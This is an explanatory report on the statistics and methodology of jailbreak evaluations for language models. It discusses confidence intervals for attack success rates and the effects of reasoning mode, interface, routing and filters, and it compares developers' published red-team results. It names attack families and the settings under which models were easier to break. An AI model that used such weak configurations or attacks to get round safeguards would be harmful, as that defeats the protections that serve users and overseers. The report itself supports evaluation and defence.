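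Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without separate safety filters. This imitates a determined attacker, who would leave the filters off. A company that runs an open-weight model behind filters would probably block more harmful requests than were blocked in the test, but perhaps more harmless ones too.

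## Stating the uncertainty and comparing two rates

An evaluation tries only some of the requests and attacks that a model could face. A different selection would give a somewhat different attack success rate, even with the same attacker and a perfect judge. Few publications report how large this difference might be. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles that found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

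### An interval for one rate

For an observed rate *r* from *n* independent attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

Six successes in 200 attempts give a success rate of 3% ± 2.4 percentage points, or a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 5.4%. If testers repeated the evaluation many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate.

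The formula relies on a normal approximation, which assumes that the results of repeated tests would form a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this fails in small samples (the CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis for the approximation). With no successes, the interval has no width, as if the tester were certain. With one to three successes in 200 attempts, its lower limit falls below zero. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which avoids both faults. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

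(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Successes in 200 attempts | Observed rate | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 6 | 3% | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 36 | 18% | 12.7% to 23.3% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 100 questions and true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is much less reliable for a model that resists most attacks. If the true attack success rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will produce no successes, and the approximation then gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

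### When no attempt succeeds

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If all 200 attempts fail, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5%. The same rule gives the 0.3% limit for the 1,000 failed attacks in FAR.AI's random search.

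This is a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of error in one direction. The exact two-sided interval allows 2.5% in each direction and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/*n*, or 1.8% for 200 attempts. Testers should state which kind of limit they publish.

The upper limit is too low if the attempts are not independent. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 20 requests and all 200 fail. If all ten attempts on a request always give the same result, the test contains only 20 independent results, and the upper limit is about 14%. The limit also applies only to successes that the judge detects. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, the limit on real successes is a third higher.

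### Attempts that are related

Attacks within one conversation all build on what the attacker has already established, and repeated attempts at one request all face the same difficulty. Results from the same conversation or request therefore form a cluster, and a second result from the same cluster adds less information than a result from a new one.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. In a test of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response, which is what users experience, may differ, because in one of the four cases about half of the sampled responses were affected. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate that rate or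 its interval.

The standard correction is the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of results in a cluster, and *ρ* is how strongly results in the same cluster resemble each other. A *ρ* of 0 means the results are independent, and a *ρ* of 1 means every result in a cluster is the same. The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect. Multiplying the interval's half-width by the square root of the design effect corrects the interval. This approximation works best when clusters are of similar size.

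The table applies the correction to GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate of 24.68%, using Cisco's averages of 466 attacks per model and 4.8 per conversation. The values of *ρ* are assumptions, because the study doesn't report one.

| Assumed *ρ* | Design effect | Effective number of attacks | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 466 | 3.9 pp | 20.8% to 28.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 218 | 5.7 pp | 19.0% to 30.4% |
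| 1 | 4.8 | 97 | 8.6 pp | 16.1% to 33.3% |

Conley and Chang calculate their half-widths using the normal approximation, with the number of attacks as *n*. They warn that this may understate uncertainty, especially when there are few attacks. With 466 attacks and a rate near 25%, the normal approximation introduces little error, but treating related attacks as independent could introduce much more.

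The choice of *ρ* can change a conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn rate of 16.20%, 8.5 points below GPT-5.4's. If the attacks are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is 3.3 to 13.6 points. If *ρ* is above about 0.45, the interval includes zero, and chance could explain the difference. The gap between Nova 2 Lite (7.89%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%) is too small to rule out chance even if the attacks are independent, so Nova 2 Lite's first place in the multi-turn ranking could be due to chance.

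A tester with the full results doesn't have to guess *ρ*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the clustered standard error (a standard error is the half-width divided by 1.96):

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *r*)(*s*ⱼ − *r*))

SE is the ordinary standard error, and *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different results in the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. Miller found that it was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on another reading test. Testers therefore need to calculate the correction for their own data. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula gives intervals that are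 too narrow when there are few clusters.

Language-model evaluations appear to understate their uncertainty often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which means that correct confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Clustering also affects how a tester should divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. Suppose the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across requests. Under Miller's formulas, four attempts on each of 200 requests then estimate the average rate only as precisely as one attempt on each of 400 requests, despite using twice as many attempts. Measuring ASR@k still requires repeated attempts, but attempts on new requests narrow the interval around the average rate more than repeated ones do. If several conversations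 pursue the same request, the tester should treat the request as the cluster, since those conversations are related too.

### Comparing models on the same requests

Some requests are hard for almost any model to refuse. When two models are tested on the same requests, a paired comparison removes the noise from this shared difficulty. The same method works for two configurations of one model, or for single-turn and multi-turn attacks on one model, if both tests use the same requests.

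Suppose a tester tries 200 requests under configurations A and B, with one attempt per request under each. Attacks succeed on 36 requests (18%) under A and 24 (12%) under B.

| | Broken under B | Not broken under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken under A** | 20 | 16 |
| **Not broken under A** | 4 | 160 |

If the tester ignores the pairing, the difference is 6 points with an interval of −1.0 to 13.0, so chance could explain it. The paired calculation uses the requests on which the configurations differ. With *b* requests broken only under A and *c* broken only under B, the standard error of the difference is:

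√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here *b* is 16 and *c* is 4, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval of 1.7 to 10.3 points. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. It gives the probability that 20 fair coin tosses would split 16 to 4 or more unevenly, which is about 1.2%. The paired analysis therefore shows that B is more resistant, which the unpaired analysis of the same data did not.

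Readers can't do this with only two published percentages. They need either the result for each request or the correlation between the two sets of results, which Miller recommends publishing. In the example, the correlation is 0.63.

A bootstrap handles more complicated measures, such as ASR@10 or a rate corrected for judge errors:

1. Draw 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats.
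2. Keep every attempt on each drawn request, under both configurations.
3. Recalculate both rates and the difference between them.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The tester has to resample whole requests, because resampling single attempts would treat related attempts as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument* follows the same rule when it tests several paraphrases of one question. But the bootstrap is unreliable when the sample is very small. If neither configuration has a success, for example, every resample gives a difference of zero. More generally, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small tests.

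### Ranking many small groups

A table that splits results by model, harm and attack type will always have a highest and a lowest cell, even if the true rates are all the same. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% in each of 20 categories, and the tester makes five attempts in each. On average, about five categories will show a rate of 0%, and there is an 89% chance that at least one will show 60% or more. A developer who read this table as a list of strengths and weaknesses would be acting on random variation.

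Cisco's multi-turn results contain only 75 attacks in each of the leading categories, even when pooled across all fifteen models. Murder (61.33%), "human-exploit" (56.00%) and "forest-exploitation" (50.67%) had the highest success rates. The margin of error on the difference between any two of these rates is about 16 points before any correction for clustering, so their order could easily change in another test.

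Comparing every pair of models can produce false differences. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so if all fifteen were equally resistant, a test with a 5% error rate would still find about five differences on average. The Holm correction reduces this risk by setting stricter thresholds for the p-values (a p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally resistant). It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/105, the next below 0.05/104, and so on until one misses its threshold. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses this correction in a study of how instructions to attackers affect results.

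*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that ranking claims are justified only when the analysis accounts for both pairing and the number of comparisons. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) makes both adjustments, so effort is no longer a good reason to omit them.

Small groups also need wider margins when a developer compares two releases. Conley and Chang suggest holding a release for review if the success rate for any of the three weakest attack templates or content types rises by more than 3 points. They chose this threshold to exceed the largest single-turn half-width in their study, which was 2.11 points for Nova Lite. But that half-width is for a single rate measured on all 2,006 prompts. The half-width for a difference between two such rates is about 3.0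 points. For a group of 200 prompts with a success rate near 30%, it is about 9 points without pairing, so a 3-point rule would often hold a release because of noise.

### Whether two rates measure the same thing

Gemini 3 Pro's multi-turn rate was 55 points above its single-turn rate in Cisco's study. Even if *ρ* were 1 for the multi-turn attacks, the margin of error on that gap would be only about 9 points, so chance can't explain the gap. However, an interval covers only sampling error and can't show whether two rates measure the same thing.

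*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets out when such a comparison is justified. A published rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, which statisticians call an estimand. For jailbreaks, it is the probability that an attack succeeds given a definition of success, a population of harmful goals, and conditions such as the attacker's access and number of tries. The paper argues that two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions:

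- **Conceptual coherence:** comparing the underlying quantities would be good evidence for the claim.
- **Measurement validity:** each rate accurately measures its own quantity.

The paper compares this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on the old one, the figures don't show that the new drug is better, because they cover different periods. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable.

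Published jailbreak comparisons have made this kind of mistake. In one that the paper examines, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. But the new attack got 392 replies to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older attack got only one reply. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is more effective.

To test the effect of repetition alone, the team sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent strength came from repetition.

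Single-turn and multi-turn rates, such as the 3% and 18% in the first worked example, also estimate different quantities. Whether a comparison between them is valid depends on the claim it is meant to support.

| Claim | What the two tests must share |
|---|---|
| Model A resists conversations better than model B | Requests, attacker, attempt budget and definition of success |
| Model A is more exposed to this multi-turn attack than to this single-turn attack | Requests and definition of success, with both budgets stated |
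| The extra turns themselves make model A easier to break | All of the above, including the total number of messages and the attacker's ability to adapt |

Every claim also requires a judge that is equally accurate in both tests, or a correction for the difference in accuracy. The example supports the second claim because both tests used the same 200 requests. It doesn't support the third, because the multi-turn attacker could send more messages and react to the replies. Cisco's gap for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't establish even the second claim in general, because the study doesn't show that both tests used the same requests.

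A buyer who has only a single-turn rate for one model and a multi-turn rate for another usually can't rank them. The buyer sometimes can if the conversations open with the same prompts as the single-turn test and the tester counts a success at any turn, including the first. If model A broke in 5% of such conversations, its single-turn rate on those prompts can't be above 5%. A single-turn rate of 30% for model B would then show that B is weaker against them.

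Even when two tests look identical, their results can fail to be valid measurements. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reviewed ten "harmful" requests about politics from a published test and found only one that a model would clearly break the developer's policy by answering. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. Judges cause similar problems. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found a case in which changing the judge or its cutoff changed which model looked more robust.

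Comparisons between kinds of harm are particularly weak, because test writers rarely make the requests equally difficult across categories. The rates would be comparable if both sets of requests came from real user traffic, but they would then measure how often each harm occurs in ordinary use, and a determined attacker might succeed much more often.

Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a developer trains a new release on the test prompts, the old and new rates no longer measure the same thing. Valid tests may also need different procedures, such as tests for the same harm in English and French. A tester can therefore use different messages for single-turn and multi-turn attacks, as long as the goals and the definition of success stay the same.

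Analysts can seldom correct for a mismatch in budget or judge after publication, because most reports don't include detailed enough records. If testers save every request, attempt, reply and verdict, others can recalculate the rates with the same budget and judge.

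## Recording the model's configuration

A published attack success rate applies to a model in one configuration, or set of settings, and changing a single setting can change the rate substantially. The clearest measured case is in Cisco's study of closed models, where Conley and Chang ran the same tests on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode on and off.

| Grok 4.1 Fast | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
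|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Reasoning mode off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Difference | 10.17 pp | 44.83 pp |

Turning reasoning on cut single-turn successes by about 30% and multi-turn successes by about half. Chance can't explain either difference. Even if all the attacks within each conversation had the same result, the margin of error on the multi-turn difference would be only about 12 points. A tester who used only single prompts would have seen that the setting mattered but missed most of its effect.

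Infosecurity Magazine reversed this result, writing that Grok "became much more vulnerable" with reasoning mode on. A customer who acted on that report would have switched reasoning off and doubled the multi-turn rate. The study labels the two configurations "R" and "NR", which are easy to confuse. A table with the setting written out in each row would probably have prevented the mistake.

### Whether reasoning mode helps in general

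Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, found that extended reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on one architecture, Kimi K2, from 97% to 42%, although the study lists the versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. But Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, showed that attackers can exploit long reasoning, with success rates of 94% to 100% on four commercial models.

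Studies from 2026 that compare the same model with reasoning on and off also disagree. The two most detailed used single prompts, so Cisco's is the only comparison that covers both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

The larger of the two studies, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 open-weight models, ten of which let the user switch reasoning on or off. The table gives its results for four of those ten on SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests that includes some known jailbreaks.

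| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, judging only the answer | Reasoning on, judging the reasoning and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 11.48% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 13.30% | 21.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 9.25% | 15.43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 9.12% | 12.31% |
| Average | 9.30% | 10.79% | 16.31% |

The team's headline rates count a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer contains harmful material. By that count, reasoning raised the average rate by 7.0 points, compared with 1.5 points if only the final answer counts. Which count is suitable depends on whether the product shows its reasoning to users, so a tester has to state which text the judge read.

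GLM-4.5-Air became safer with reasoning on by either count. With reasoning on, both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and Seed-OSS also became safer against known jailbreaks, while the Qwen3 models and Huawei's openPangu became less safe.

Much of the evidence against reasoning mode comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B's share of safe replies fell from 75.6% to 52.0% with reasoning on, and a Pangu model's fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found a clear decline on Qwen3-8B. These repeated results make the finding for that model more secure, but they provide little evidence about models from other developers.

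In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) sent 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts to four small open-weight models, 32 times each with reasoning off and 32 times with it on. Turning reasoning on left the model's usual response (refusing or complying) unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The other three, including Qwen3-8B, tended to comply more with both. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Cisco's study gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so part of Grok's improvement could also reflect greater caution with all requests.

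### Levels of reasoning effort

Many newer models offer several levels of reasoning effort instead of a simple switch. The levels can matter much less than the switch did for Grok. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded within one attempt 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. Within ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The effect on jailbreaks could differ.

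A model can also look safer at high effort simply because it finishes fewer tasks. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, using a harmful and a harmless version of each task. On the harmful versions, GPT-6.1 Sol did harm in 3.6% of runs at low effort and 0.2% at high effort. But 94.7% of the high-effort runs never finished, compared with 26.0% at low effort. On the harmless versions, the share of completed tasks fell from 83.6% at low effort to 24.2% at high effort.

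Among the harmful-version runs that finished, about 5% did harm at low effort and 4% at high effort (one run in about 24). Testers who vary the effort level should therefore publish the share of unfinished attempts next to the attack success rate. They should also record any limit on steps or reasoning length, since a tight limit can produce the same false improvement.

Turning reasoning on or off doesn't guarantee how much a model reasons. According to *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), models that offer both modes write longer and more reflective answers, even with reasoning off, than models built only to answer directly. A tester can check for this by recording the length of each reply and, where the provider reports it, the amount of reasoning.

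### Proposed reasons for each direction

Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a problem before it answers. Li, Zhen and colleagues suggest that reflection can also return a model to a safe reply after it has started towards an unsafe one. This might help most in a conversation where the harmful goal emerges over several messages. That would be consistent with Grok's larger multi-turn improvement, but Cisco didn't test this explanation.

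*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that some models gain more than others because extra reasoning helps a model apply what it learned in training. Reasoning would then help most when an attack resembles the training material, and models with stronger safety training should benefit most. The GPT-OSS models fit this prediction, because they were among the safest in the Huawei team's tests and reasoning improved them further. Grok fits it badly, because it had the highest multi-turn rate of Cisco's fifteen models when tested without reasoning, yet improved a great deal with it.

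Long reasoning could make a model easier to jailbreak by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. Nolan (2025), in *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, reports attack success rates of 27% with minimal reasoning, 51% with reasoning of natural length and at least 80% when attackers extended the reasoning. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses* offers a related explanation, that each step of reasoning gives a harmful prompt another chance to make the model comply.

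Whether the attacker can see the model's reasoning also matters. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning made small open-weight models more resistant to attacks when the attacker couldn't see it, but less resistant when the attacker could. Longer reasoning has more places for harmful detail to appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

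Ri and colleagues doubt that models deliberate much about whether to refuse. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reasoning. Given one harmful prompt that the model later refused and one that it later answered, the classifier correctly picked out the refused prompt 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

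Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the reasoning does influence the outcome. When they held one reasoning text fixed, the model's decision varied much less than it did across different texts. In some models, small differences in the opening sentence determined the decision. Both findings can be true if the first few sentences of the reasoning largely determine the outcome. But both teams studied open models, and neither finding explains a 45-point drop on a large commercial one.

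A tester therefore can't predict from the name of the setting whether reasoning will raise or lower the rate. Each model needs its own comparison, with the same requests, attacker and judge in both modes.

### The other settings

**Model version.** Developers can update a model without changing its product name, so testers should record the full dated version and the dates of the test. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 resisted biology attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3. But a newer version isn't always more resistant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts 477 successes for one family of automated attacks against Claude Fable 5 and 670 against Fable 5.1, which is a higher success rate if both models faced the same number of attempts.

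**Temperature.** Temperature can change ASR@k even when it barely affects ASR@1. "Default temperature" is not precise enough, because the recommended values for Ri and colleagues' four models ranged from 0.6 to 1.0.

The effect of a system prompt can depend on other settings. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports that adding worked examples to defensive system prompts consistently made models less safe in reasoning mode but not in ordinary mode. Testers should record the exact text of the system prompt, including any examples, or note that there was none.

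Wu and Xiang warn that models which use tools while they reason can remain vulnerable even if their reasoning is hidden. This warning is a reason to record which tools were available, but it doesn't show how much tools affect the attack success rate. A direct test would give the same model the same harmful requests with and without tools.

**Conversation memory** could carry a refusal, or something the attacker established, from one conversation into the next, so that a new attempt doesn't start fresh. Testers should clear it between attempts unless they want to measure its effect. None of the studies here varied it.

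Filters can stop a request before the model answers, as they did in FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5. Li, Zhen and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes returned an error from a separate safety mechanism instead of a refusal. Counting filter blocks and model refusals separately lets a customer see how much protection would remain if the filter failed or wasn't available.

**Interface.** The interface used to send a request can affect the success rate more than the attack does. When Li, Zhen and colleagues sent DeepSeek V3.2 plain harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, the success rate was 1.73% through a chat interface and 40.58% through a text-completion interface. CYGNET's success rate in the 2024 study of human attackers also depended on the interface.

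**Routing.** A product may send some messages to a different model without telling the user. TechRepublic, citing NBC News, reported that GPT-5 resisted all 20 jailbreak tests, while GPT-5-mini failed 49% of its tests. ChatGPT sometimes switched to the smaller model when a user reached a usage limit. With only 20 tests, GPT-5's true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, but the gap between the models is still large. Testers should save the model name returned with each reply and test any fallback model separately. If they can't tell which model answered, the result applies to the product and not to a named model.

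Conley and Chang ask providers to document how reasoning mode, system prompt settings, temperature and guardrail levels affect safety. Their study measured only the effect of reasoning mode, and there is much less evidence on the other settings.

### Which configurations to test

Testing every combination of settings quickly becomes impractical. Three effort levels and two options for each of six other settings make 3 × 2⁶, or 192, configurations. With 200 requests, and ten single-turn and ten multi-turn attempts per request, a full test would take 768,000 attempts. Three configurations are enough to address the most important questions.

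| Configuration | Why test it |
|---|---|
| The default | Most customers will use it |
| The weakest that a customer can select | An attacker with the same access can select it too |
| The one behind the published capability scores | Readers can see how safe the model was when it earned those scores |

The default and the capability configuration are usually easy to identify, but the tester has to search for the weakest one. The tester can start from the default and change one setting at a time, using the same requests throughout, and then test the changes that raised the attack success rate together, because settings may behave differently in combination. This search can miss settings that weaken the model only in combination, so the report should call the result the weakest configuration found.

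The search should include conversations, where the 45-point difference would be hard to miss. Grok's difference on single prompts was 10 points. With 200 independent prompts per configuration and no pairing, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points, so a tester could easily miss it. After the search, the tester should measure the chosen configuration again on new requests, because the highest of several noisy rates is likely to be higher than the true rate.

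The settings a customer can select depend on their access. A chat product user may be able to change only the reasoning level, while a software developer may also control the system prompt, temperature and tools. A filter belongs in this search only if the customer can turn it off. The unfinished runs in *SEAM* are also a reason to check that each configuration can still complete harmless tasks. Otherwise, the search may select a broken configuration over a useful but vulnerable one.

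Including the capability configuration prevents a developer from advertising a model's abilities at one setting and its safety at another. In *SWE-Test* (2026), which measures how well models find software flaws, GLM-5.1 with feedback passed 25.0% of trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Each level had only 60 trials, so chance could explain the difference. But a real increase of that size would make successful misuse more serious even if the attack success rate stayed the same.

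Raising a model's effort level doesn't always improve its performance. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, going from low to high effort improved the scores of five of the ten models, made no clear difference to four and lowered one. That model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it kept running out of steps. Testers should therefore copy the exact settings used for the published capability scores, including step limits and tools, rather than assume that the highest effort level is right. If those settings are also the default, one test can serve both purposes.

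## What developers' model documentation reports

Buyers who want to know how a model behaves in each configuration usually look first at the developer's system card. The leading developers publish attack results, but each chooses its own tests, measures and baselines, so readers can rarely compare two cards directly.

### The Grok 4.1 card, item by item

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is only six pages long, but it contains more than many readers would expect. xAI tested the model with reasoning mode on ("Thinking") and off ("Non-Thinking"). It sent several thousand harmful requests in six languages as single prompts, and also tried a stored set of jailbreak templates. A separate model judged whether Grok had helped or refused. The table gives the share of requests that Grok answered.

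| Test | Thinking | Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 7% | 5% |
| "User" jailbreak | 2% | 0% |
| "System" jailbreak | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful tasks for an agent, without a jailbreak (AgentHarm) | 14% | 4% |

In Thinking mode, Grok's reported answer rate was 7% without a jailbreak and 2% with one, although a jailbreak is meant to raise the rate. The reason may be the way xAI counts. It describes the jailbreak test as measuring whether a template makes the model answer requests that it would previously have refused. If the 2% is a share of only those refused requests, the successes from the two tests should be added together. Out of 3,000 requests, for example, Grok would answer 210 without a jailbreak and about 56 of the other 2,790 with one, a total of 8.9%. If the 2% is a share of all requests, the templates may have made the model refuse more often. In both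 cases an attacker could leave the jailbreak out, and so could get answers to at least 7% of requests in Thinking mode.

xAI rounds every rate to two decimal places. On 3,000 attempts, a rate of 0.00 could hide up to 14 successes. Rounding also means that the 7% and 5% could be anywhere from one to three points apart, and with 3,000 requests per mode the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.2 points. The ten-point gap on agent tasks is too large to be a rounding effect, but xAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate its margin of error.

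| What a reader needs | What xAI reports for Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Single-turn rate | Yes, with and without jailbreaks |
| Multi-turn rate | Not stated |
| Attempt budget | Not stated |
| Attackers | A stored set of templates |
| Judge | A separate model, with no accuracy figures |
| Confidence interval | Not stated |
| Results by reasoning mode | Yes |
| System prompt and filters | Production system prompt on; input filter scored separately |
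| Temperature | Not stated |

The separate filter scores are useful because they show how much protection depends on the filter. It missed 3% of requests for restricted biology knowledge, and 20% when xAI added a prompt injection. For chemistry, it missed 0% without the injection and 12% with it. Measuring how many attacks get past both the model and the filter requires a test of the whole product. Multiplying the model's 2% by the filter's 20% to get 0.4% would be unreliable, because the two tests used different requests, and wording that gets past the filter may also be more likely to get past the model.

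xAI measured Grok 4.1's dangerous capabilities in Thinking mode, after removing the safeguards. A reader who wants to set those capability scores beside a safety result should therefore use the Thinking column, which has the higher answer rate in every row.

### Results from four developers

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives the share of harmful single requests that received a harmless reply, with and without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning mode. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also compares the model with and without the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.1, describes results for both single requests and conversations.

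OpenAI reports its results in several documents. *Path to Astra* gives refusal rates in jailbreak tests on cybersecurity. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes the model as much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories".

According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and model cards summarise them. Its February 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, reports internal safety test results as changes from an earlier model.

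The table lists only what these documents contain, so an item missing from a row may still appear elsewhere in the developer's documentation. The table doesn't cover Amazon, Meta or the developers of open-weight models.

| Model | Published result | Conditions and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (±0.29%) harmless replies to harmful single requests | English only; separate results by reasoning mode |
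| Claude Opus 5 | Multi-turn behaviour in line with Opus 4.8 | Tested with the claude.ai system prompt and without any |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single requests, about level with Mythos 5 in conversations | Compared with Anthropic's own models |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% refusals in cyber jailbreak tests | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rise or fall in each safety score | Automated tests, without human red-teaming |
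| Grok 4.1 | 7% and 5% of harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | Separate results by reasoning mode; production system prompt |

All four developers have newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a Gemini 4 Argon card updated on 13 October 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

### Why a "not unsafe" score is not 100% minus the attack success rate

OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* defines a measure called "not_unsafe", for which an automatic grader checks that the model produced no output that is unsafe under OpenAI's policy. Outside testers usually check instead whether the attacker got the requested help.

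Suppose a model faces 1,000 jailbreak attempts and the grader marks 60 replies as unsafe, for a "not unsafe" score of 94%. Of those 60 replies, 35 give the attacker the requested material, and 25 break the developer's policy in some other way, for example by adding an insult to a refusal. Another 40 replies give the attacker the requested material, but the policy allows it. If an attack succeeds when the attacker gets the requested material, the attack success rate is (35 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 7.5%, rather than the 6% a reader would get by subtracting the "not unsafe" score from 100%.

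The prompts can also differ. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 on ordinary requests that violate its usage policy, and 98.76% of the replies were harmless. A jailbreak might succeed much more often than 1.24% of the time.

Refusal rates, such as OpenAI's for Astra, are easier to convert to attack success rates. If the grader identifies refusals correctly, at most 8.5% of the attempts on Astra succeeded, and at most 41% of those on GPT-5.6 Sol. The true success rates may be lower, because some replies that weren't refusals may have been useless to an attacker.

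The 41% and FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol can both be right. OpenAI presents the refusal figures as evidence about the model layer, while FAR.AI tested the model behind the provider's filters and counted only universal jailbreaks. The filters may have stopped much of what the model would have answered, though neither source reports how much.

Developers report some results in words instead of numbers. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", after testing by its own staff and outsiders. Three months later it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Such statements may rest on a great deal of expert work, but a buyer can't calculate an attack success rate from them.

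### Scripted conversations, adaptive attackers and agents

To interpret a result labelled "multi-turn", a reader needs to know whether the conversations were scripted or adaptive, and who or what the attacker was. If a developer keeps using an old attacking model while its own models improve, its reported scores may steadily improve for that reason alone.

OpenAI's phrase "longer trajectories" could mean many messages from an attacker or one request followed by many steps with software tools, since a trajectory is the whole record of what a model did in a session. AgentHarm is a test of the second kind, in which an agent is told to carry out an explicitly malicious task. xAI's 14% and 4% on that test therefore can't be used as multi-turn attack success rates, even though the agent may take many steps.

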